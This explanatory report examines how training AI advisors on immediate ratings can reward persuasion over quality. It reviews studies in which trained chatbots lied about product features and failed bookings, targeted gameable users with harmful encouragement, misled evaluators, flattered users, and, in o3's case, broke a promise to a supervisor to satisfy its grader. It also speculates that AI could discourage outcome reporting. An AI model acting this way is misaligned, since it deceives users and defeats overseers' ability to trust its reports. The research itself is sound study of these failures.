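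Whether optimization improves on the base policy depends on how good the base policy's plans already are. Suppose its plans use little of the budget, with an average quality of 0.2B and an average persuasiveness of 0.1B, so the average outcome is 0.15B. Training then helps slightly at w = 0.8 and does serious harm at w = 0.3, while ratings rise at least fourfold in both cases. If the base policy's average quality were 0.5B, training would make the plans worse at both values of w.

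The outcome is negative whenever w is less than hm, regardless of B. A more capable advisor has a larger budget, so it does proportionally more good when w is above hm and more harm when w is below it. Nobody has measured w, m or h for career advice, so the numbers only illustrate how these quantities combine to determine the outcome.

Economists use similar models to study pay. *Multitask principal–agent analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several tasks or aspects, such as teaching, where pay might depend on students' test scores. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) follow the economist George Baker in describing a flawed measure by the angle between two arrows, one pointing toward the mix of effort that raises the measure fastest and the other toward the mix the employer values most. In the one-period version of their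 model, the best bonus shrinks as the angle widens and reaches zero at 90°, beyond which an employer does better to pay nothing for the measure. The angle for the accountant's plan is 78° at w = 0.8 and 100° at w = 0.3.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that, whichever training method developers use, an optimized AI puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. "Too little" here means less than in an ideal division of effort, so the AI could still be much better than the base policy. Their model has no equivalent of h, because effort never does direct harm in it. An argument that optimization does real damage therefore has to rely on h or on a base policy that was already good.

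### Why a good correlation gives no warning

Ratings can predict outcomes well over the base policy's plans even when training on them would do harm. Let σq and σp be the standard deviations of quality and persuasiveness over those plans, and suppose the two vary independently. Then

r = (wσq² − hmσp²) / √((w²σq² + m²σp²) × (σq² + h²σp²))

If quality varies five times as much as persuasiveness, the correlation r is 0.77 at w = 0.3 and 0.94 at w = 0.8, where training does much less damage. The rater mostly compares plans that are about equally persuasive, so differences in ratings mostly reflect quality. If luck accounts for 93% of the variance in outcomes, r at w = 0.3 falls to 0.2. Correlations of 0.77 and 0.94 look reassuring, but neither shows what will happen once the advisor can make its plans far more persuasive.

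Selecting among the base policy's own plans is much safer in this example. If quality and persuasiveness are normally distributed, best-of-n raises quality 7.5 times as much as persuasiveness, because the available plans differ mainly in quality. A strong KL penalty has a similar effect, but as developers relax it, the advisor moves toward the highest-rated plan it can write, which at w = 0.3 is mostly persuasion.

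Kaarbøe and Olsen describe the same pattern in schools, where test scores can be informative until a school starts to pay teachers for them and teachers "teach to the test". They say teachers may do this even without bonuses, since good scores can lead to a raise or a better class later. A company that never trains its advisor on ratings, but releases whichever version users rate highest, creates a weaker form of the same pressure.

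In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change. So this reward model didn't produce overconfidence on its own, and penalizing length apparently made the model more likely to raise its score in another way.

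They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if somebody knows the true value of every answer. So developers have to examine what the model writes after optimization. For a career advisor, they can already measure whether its plans have become longer or more confident, but finding out whether the plans have become worse takes ten years.

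### Why long horizons make it worse

As a plan's horizon grows, the rater can check less of it, so w should fall. A plan for next week depends mostly on facts available today, while the accountant's plan depends on interest rates, her health, tax software that doesn't exist yet, and how these affect one another. In a related argument, Wang and Huang say that possible interactions in AI systems that use tools grow with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation effort usually grows more slowly. Likewise, a plan with 10 steps has 45 pairs of steps that could interfere with each other, and one with 20 steps has 190. A rater with 15 minutes will check some of the steps but few of the pairs.

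If w falls from 0.8 for advice about next month to 0.3 for advice about the next decade, with m and h unchanged, the same training process improves the short-term advice and makes the long-term advice worse. But m and h might also get worse for long-term advice, because a rater with few facts may rely more on tone, and a bad ten-year plan has longer to do harm.

Long horizons also delay correction. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out the same evening and can rate the next one accordingly, but an advisor on ten-year plans would collect ratings for ten years before it had a track record. Until then, competition for discriminating customers could not weed it out for a poor record, as it does in an optimistic view of experts that Tetlock describes in a commentary for Project Syndicate.

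According to the economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, a signal is worth including in someone's pay if it carries information about what they did that the other signals lack, even if it is noisy. Pay should therefore depend on late results when they are informative. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, calls it "clearly unsound" that companies in the 1990s let executives sell their stock options so quickly, because this encourages them to focus on the short term. A foresight rating is a more extreme case, since the advisor receives its whole reward on the day it gives the advice.

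### Long-range advice that raters can check

Some advice about the distant future is easy to judge today. Suppose the advisor tells the accountant to keep her $60,000 in a fund that returns 5% a year after fees, instead of one that holds the same shares but returns 4% because it charges more. After ten years she would have about $97,700 instead of $88,800. A rater can confirm the $8,900 difference with a calculator, and it holds reasonably well whatever the market does, so w is high even though the horizon is ten years.

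Short horizons don't guarantee a high w either. In the word game that Levari and colleagues studied, players learned their scores within a minute and still mistook more advice for better advice. The horizon's length matters less than how much of the outcome depends on things the rater can verify. The risk of rewarding persuasion is greatest when the advice's reasoning is hard to check and its outcome comes late, as with the decision to open a practice.

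Advisors could therefore raise w by showing their reasoning. Holmström did this in his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate whose factory managers distrusted a 23-year-old mathematician from headquarters. He built small planning models for individual factories and explained the reasons for each model's results to the managers. He recalls that the explanation was key because it showed he had come to learn what his model was missing. The managers could judge the reasoning because they knew their own factories better than he did.

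A rater seldom has that advantage over an AI advisor, and checking the reasoning has two further weaknesses. First, raters can verify the steps they are shown more easily than they can notice an omission, such as the failure rate. Second, a plan can pass every check and still be likely to fail. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole plan has a 35% chance. A rater who finds every step plausible may well rate the plan as if its chance were 90%. Checking the reasoning therefore works for arithmetic and simple comparisons, however distant the outcome, but works much less well for long chains of plausible guesses.

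### What raters reward

The model assumes that something changes ratings without improving advice, and confidence is the best-documented candidate. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which people sold advice. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even when some sellers were better than others.

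Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reprints a news report on experiments by Moore in which people bought advice on guessing weights. The most confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. Wrong answers showed up quickly, and in later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had given them, but the buyers' attraction to confidence outweighed this.

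The escalation disappeared when buyers only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser. This may matter for AI training, because reward models usually learn from raters who compare competing answers. An answer that admits doubt may look worse beside a confident one than it would alone.

Tetlock found something similar among political experts in the research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He told Knowledge at Wharton that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes him as saying that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that fame was the one consistent difference between better and worse forecasters, and that the more famous ones did worse. This is a correlation, and fame might cause overconfidence rather than result from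 it, but either way demand for experts didn't select for accuracy.

For language models, there is clearer evidence that raters dislike expressed doubt than that they like expressed certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for phrases such as "I'm not sure" in datasets of human preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, and raters liked plain statements with neither kind of phrase best.

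A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference than the human raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by different ways of beginning an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to preferring the plain one 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model scored only openings, while the human data were full answers, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight human preference into a strong one.

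Newer reward models still favor answers that sound confident. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, most of them close to the best available. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, although an ideal judge would prefer the hedged ones because the hedge warns the reader. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by removing the part of each model's internal activity that represented hedging, so developers can correct this particular bias once they know about it.

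*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies of how language models communicate risk. In one, the models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A user who is afraid of losing her savings might therefore hear less about the odds than one who is just curious.

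Other studies support the assumption that persuasion does harm, because people act on answers that express no doubt. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw only the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, nearly as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. People thus take the absence of stated uncertainty as good news, as they do the missing error message in Lang and colleagues' example.

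In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), experimenters added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. When the experimenters instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of 42 were on correct turns, and the benefit was no longer statistically clear. Training that removes well-placed hedges therefore removes a protection against accepting the AI's mistakes.

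Persuasion can also help. If the accountant's plan is good, a confident presentation may help her stick with it through two tedious years, and h would then be negative. The sign of h can therefore depend on the quality of the plan, which a single value hides. But raters who can't tell good plans from bad ones will reward confidence in both, and bad plans do more damage when people follow them.

Training pushes an advisor toward whichever style its rater overrates, and that style can also be excessive hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares individual claims. The training needed a safeguard against "systematic hedging", in which a model fills its captions with phrases like "hard to tell". Each caption is allowed some hedges without penalty, depending on its length, and each extra one cuts the reward by about 10%. A rater who punished every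 false statement in a career plan might similarly get a plan so vague that nothing in it could be false.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial Goodhart by the presence of an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. An advisor that omits failure rates resembles this case because it exploits a weakness of its raters, but it may have no such goal if it has merely picked up the habit from training.

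Causal Goodhart describes the model better. It includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where someone changes a measure directly without affecting what it was meant to track, as when a teacher alters a student's grades. Among the base policy's plans, ratings and outcomes are correlated because quality raises both. Persuasion raises the rating independently of quality, and it is slightly worse than altering grades because it also lowers the outcome.

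The formulas for U and V are the same for every plan in the model, ordinary or extreme. This differs from extremal Goodhart, though the optimized plans also look like a case of it because they are far more persuasive than anything the base policy writes. Optimization instead makes persuasion, which used to be nearly constant, vary a great deal. The tax scheme did its damage through a rare kind of plan that best-of-n either drew or didn't, whereas persuasion can increase a little with each round of training without any single plan looking strange.

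*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is a very broad category, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the other kinds are defined mostly in statistical terms. It suggests treating corrupted information as a separate case, where an agent finds it easier to deceive the person in charge than to achieve the goal. Manheim replies that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent kinds, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, persuading the rater is causal Goodhart whether or not the advisor has goals, and it is also adversarial if the advisor pursues high ratings as a goal.

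What developers should do depends on whether an advisor persuades raters out of habit or as a way to get high ratings. If persuasion is a habit, ratings that stop rewarding it should gradually train it away. An advisor that pursued high ratings would look for another weakness in the ratings to exploit, and might behave differently when it predicted that its answers would not be rated.

Wang and Huang avoid the question of goals by assuming only that an AI acts as if it were maximizing something. They propose to measure how much evaluation drives its behavior by comparing what it does with and without evaluation. This test is better suited to detecting a goal than a habit, which it could miss completely, because an advisor that has learned to sound confident will do so whether or not it is being evaluated. They also conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that sufficiently capable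 AI systems go from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. A career advisor might do that by discouraging clients from reporting how their plans turned out.

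## Experiments that trained advisors on immediate ratings

If training can reward persuasion more than quality, an advisor's ratings should sometimes rise while the people who follow its advice do worse. Researchers have tested this by training language models on ratings or similar rewards and checking the results against an answer key, a product table or a separate judge. None trained a career advisor. The closest experiment, by Liang and colleagues (final version published July 2026), uses chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or a course.

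### Shopping advice rated before and after the purchase

In the shopping version, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has three options. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each option. The customer can't see the features, and sometimes can't see the prices either, so she has to rely on the chatbot. The table lists some features only as "not specified".

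The outcome, which Liang and colleagues call true utility, is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a television without the feature she needs. If the television has the feature, the outcome is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so buying the cheapest suitable one scores 1.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater. It read conversations with two stores' chatbots and picked the more satisfying one. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of the three settings and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization.

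Liang and colleagues ran the training with two kinds of ratings. In one arm, the rater gave foresight ratings, right after the conversation. In the other, the simulated customer decided what to buy and found out whether it had the required feature before rating. They call this partial hindsight because the customer learns nothing about the options she turned down.

Hindsight ratings should be harder to inflate. A false claim about the resolution raises foresight value, which is the outcome the customer expects. Hindsight value is the average outcome over the situations that a world model, a language model that simulates what happens next, predicts. If developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the false claim can't change the model's predictions. It can only lead the customer to make a worse purchase, which lowers hindsight value. The world model may still make mistakes,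 but what the chatbot tells the customer can't cause them.

The results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping advisor were as follows, with satisfaction converted back to the original scale of 1 to 5.

| Training method | Ratings used | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 4.9 | −0.51 |
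| Direct preference optimization | Partial hindsight | 3.7 | 0.18 |

A score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. Nearly all the customers still gave the service top ratings. True utility fell steadily during training while satisfaction rose, so the trained model gave worse advice than the base policy. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when trained as a restaurant guide and as a course advisor.

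In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The table listed two 8K models, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third model at $1,010 with no resolution specified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that the $1,010 model had 8K resolution, and she bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model.

Reinforcement learning on immediate ratings did more damage than direct preference optimization, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. That fits the idea that stronger optimization does more harm, although the two methods differ in other ways. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility after reinforcement learning was still 0.12, so the world model didn't have to be good.

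Training on immediate shopping ratings also worsened Llama-3-8B's performance outside shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented facts, its accuracy fell by seven points on two of three tasks. On another benchmark, TrustLLM, its average score for avoiding invented facts fell by only one point. Hindsight training improved scores on both benchmarks.

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still mislead customers about options they didn't buy. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the options had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, it had the racks, and she never found out that the cheaper one had them too. Her outcome was 0.81 by the study's formula, so the harm was small, but an advisor could learn to hide better alternatives because people seldom see what they missed.

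### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one from each arm, on 200 people recruited online. Each person handled one of ten shopping scenarios, and ten people saw each scenario with each chatbot. They chose questions from a short menu, read answers the chatbot had written beforehand, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

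| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots almost equally at first. Ratings varied by about a point from person to person, so a difference of 0.05 between groups of 100 is too small to distinguish from chance. A company that compared the chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer either. If a much larger trial had confirmed the difference, the company would have released the higher-rated chatbot, which was the worse of the two.

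Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not significantly among those who used the other chatbot (p = 0.47). If each test used all 100 people in the group, r was about 0.34 for the hindsight chatbot and about 0.07, positive or negative, for the other. If the weaker correlation was positive, its true value could still be above 0.2, and the difference between the two correlations is only just significant. The evidence that the two groups differed in true utility is much stronger (p = 0.00000004).

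The human participants were not actually buying anything, and half of them finished within five minutes. No group used the base policy, so the evidence that training made the advice worse comes from the simulated customers. The results from the human participants do show that the immediate-ratings chatbot was worse than having no chatbot and buying nothing.

Liang and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-70B was a fair substitute for human raters by having 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios. The majority agreed with the model's choice in all ten. With only ten scenarios, though, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

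The experiment strongly favored persuasion because the customer could check a feature only by asking the chatbot, so quality had little direct effect on her rating. A rater can check at least some of the accountant's plan. But the outcome was easier to simulate than in career advice, because the "future" was a fact already in the table. The world model only had to output whether the television had 8K.

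### More convincing answers, and a failed replication

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on two tasks that had known right answers and gave raters something to check. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

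Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, much too long to read in that time. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
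|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so their errors weren't due to a lack of effort. The trained reading models invented more plausible statistics and gave answers with fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests.

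Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated with real correctness at 0.49, far better than the 0.2 assumed for career plans. Training still raised approval without raising correctness.

The training behind these results, which became a standard example of the danger, had serious faults. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. In about 87% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the right answer from what remained. The reward models were not given the story, so they could only score how good an argument sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

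Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. When they switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

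The replication covers one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models therefore still holds for those models. But it is now poor evidence that ordinary training produces such models when the reward model has the information it needs. Wen argues that human judges in earlier work didn't see the full text of the story either, so limited information was part of the design. The published description of the experiment doesn't mention this limit.

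The faulty version may be more relevant to long-range advice. A reward model without the story is in much the same position as a rater who can't know what will happen by 2036, except that developers can supply the story. Together, the two versions suggest that the same training method can improve answers when the reward depends on checkable facts and fail to improve them when it doesn't. They are weaker evidence about harm, because the untrained models were already about as accurate as guessing between two options, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. A career advisor that starts out giving sensible plans has more room to get worse.

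### Advisors that can identify the easiest raters

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but a user who rates the advice she receives has just described herself over several messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how an advisor can use that information. They trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, political questions, and advice to people who were unsure about doing something harmful.

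In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but the simulated user couldn't see that. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users rated it badly when it admitted the error. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the bad consequences of things like trying a first cigarette. The simulated users then had a good time and rated the chatbot well. Williams and colleagues admit that this part is unrealistic.

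In the therapy setting, only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would give harmful encouragement a good rating. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. This is the same problem as in the tax scheme example, but with users instead of plans, and r measured over all users would hardly reveal it. For example, an accountant who writes that she has decided to resign and just wants someone to agree may get different advice from one who asks for the odds.

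Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training set, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and began talking users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

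All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behavior. The study therefore shows how training on such ratings affects a chatbot, but not how many real people would give them. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues rewarded the chatbot for ratings over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior. They suspect that their training method was too unstable to optimize over more steps.

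### Training for persuasion and its effect on accuracy

The largest experiment with real people used persuasion as the reward. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used GPT-4o to fact-check 466,769 claims, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

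Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n, a mild form of selection here, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 per turn when n is 12. On two open models, this selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

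The effect on commercial models was weaker. In one study, selection didn't make them more persuasive (−0.08 points), and in another it added 0.80 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from. Another method was to train open models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations. This made their claims 4.89 percentage points more accurate but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive. Whether optimizing for persuasion reduces accuracy therefore depends partly on the method.

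False claims may have been a side effect of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion was associated with the number of checkable claims, with each additional claim corresponding to 0.3 points more opinion change. People in the word game similarly judged advice to be better when there was more of it. In the accountant's plan, 25 true claims in favor of opening a practice can be as one-sided as 25 dubious ones, so removing every false sentence might leave most of the plan's persuasive power.

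A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the original shift in opinion. But the experiment measured opinions and factual accuracy, not whether participants were better off, and the models were instructed to persuade. Training an advisor on ratings would reward persuasion only to the extent that raters mistake it for quality.

### Following the grader instead of the user

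Those experiments can't show whether a model persuades out of habit or because it has learned to aim for high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's answers.

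In the test, researchers change that belief by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite, while in the other's, the preferences are swapped. If the copies' behavior then differs in line with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

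Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it couldn't finish the job without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
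|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply learned the documents better. In two of the four main coding evaluations, the gap grew clearly for some pairings but not for others.

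This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, and not just to repeat habits that happened to score well. The model, o3, was far more capable than the others in this section, except some of the commercial models Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But its graders in this run weren't people judging advice, and users never received these versions of the model. If a career advisor acquired the same tendency, telling raters to reward honest failure rates would make it mention those rates wherever it expected a rater to look.

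### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

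The update introduced the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and added fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback probably strengthened the shift toward flattery. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have caused the problem. It has not published a comparison that isolates the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from ratings.

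According to OpenAI, automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. Ratings could therefore favor the flattering version both in training and in the release decision.

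OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but satisfaction after a month is still a rating, and the accountant could be happy with her plan for years before it failed.

Staff recognized the problem within about two days because gushing replies are easy to recognize. A plan that exaggerates a person's chances by a third doesn't look strange, and early monitoring would not show how the plan turned out.

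### How far the results extend to ten-year advice

The studies differ in what they rewarded and in how long they waited to see the results.

| Source | What training or selection rewarded | Models | Time until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customers' preferences | 7–8 billion parameters | Minutes |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models, or two easy tests | 7 billion parameters | Minutes |
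| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 2–27 billion parameters | Simulated |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change of opinion | From 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.5 | Minutes, with one follow-up after a month |
| Højmark and colleagues | Automated grading | o3, and open models | None |
| OpenAI | Several signals, including users' clicks | GPT-4o | Days |

None of these experiments measured r over years, or compared the same training at short and long horizons using people who lived through the outcome. The British trial in which people acted on GPT-4o's personal advice followed up with them two to three weeks later, but it didn't train the model on their ratings.

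The experiments that tracked what happened to a user mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the advisors of 2026. A stronger advisor knows more about taxes and small businesses, but it can also argue better for a bad plan. In the model of quality and persuasion, more capability magnifies whichever result the ratings already favor, so these experiments don't show whether a stronger advisor would do more good or more harm.

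Luck would also make the same damage much harder to detect. In the test with 200 people, the two chatbots' average outcomes differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, because a false claim about a television determined whether the purchase succeeded. Suppose two career advisors differed just as much in the quality of their plans, but the choice of plan accounted for only 4% of the variance in how people fared. The difference in outcomes would shrink to about 0.16 standard deviations. A trial would then need about 630 people per advisor, all followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

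## Better raters and longer deliberation

A company is unlikely to follow 1,260 people for ten years before it releases an advisor, so it has to improve the ratings it can collect now. It can add raters, select or train them better, or give them more time. For best-of-n, the value of each remedy depends on how much it raises r. For training, it also matters whether the remedy removes systematic rater error or only noise.

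### Adding raters

The averaging formula from the key-pressing forecasts also shows what a bigger panel would do for the accountant. For k raters who each have an outcome correlation of r, and whose scores correlate with one another at ρ, it gives

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rater's scores correlate with outcomes at r = 0.2 and with another rater's scores at ρ = 0.3, averaging ten raters raises the correlation with outcomes to 0.33. Averaging a hundred raises it to 0.36, and adding more can't raise it above 0.37. In best-of-n selection, adding the first few raters improves the result with far fewer ratings than adding plans does. If ten people rate each of 100 plans, the winner's expected outcome is 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. With one rater per plan, the system would have to choose among about 30,000 plans to match that.

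Adding raters helps only up to a limit, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. If the correlation between raters is ρ = 0.3, 70% of the variance in a rater's scores comes from things particular to that rater, such as mood, tiredness and personal quirks, and 30% is shared by all raters. Averaging ten raters cuts the individual part from 0.70 to 0.07 but leaves the shared part at 0.30. If luck plays no role in outcomes, only 0.04 of that 0.30 reflects how good the plans are, and the other 0.26 is shared error, such as a liking for confident prose. More of the 0.30 may be good judgment if luck does affect outcomes.

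Averaging also makes a shared error larger relative to the spread of scores. Suppose confident wording raises every rater's score by half a standard deviation. Across plans, the average of ten raters has a standard deviation only 0.61 times that of one rater's scores, so the same increase is now 0.82 standard deviations. The effect of real quality grows by the same factor. In the model of quality and persuasion, the highest-rated plan depends only on the ratio of w to m, which averaging doesn't change, so a fully optimized advisor would write the same plan for ten raters as for one.

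A reward model already averages over its raters. If it learned perfectly what they have in common, its scores would correlate with outcomes at 0.37 even with one rating per plan. Hiring ten raters per plan would then mainly reduce the number of plans the developer needs.

Recruiting raters who make different mistakes helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. If ρ fell from 0.3 to 0.1 and r stayed at 0.2, the average rating from ten raters would have a correlation of 0.46 with outcomes, and the limit would rise to 0.63. For the accountant's plan, a panel might include tax advisers, career counselors and people whose own practices failed. They would probably disagree about many things, but they might all still favor confident prose.

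### Choosing and training raters

The best evidence that some people predict better than others, and that people can improve, comes from the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran it from 2011 to 2015 as an entry in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

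Forecasters' skill was fairly stable. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports a correlation of 0.65 between their accuracy in one year and the next. Each year the project named the top 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% kept that status the following year. If scores follow a bell curve, only a little over a quarter would stay in the top 2% at that correlation. The project put superforecasters together in elite teams, which may explain part of the difference.

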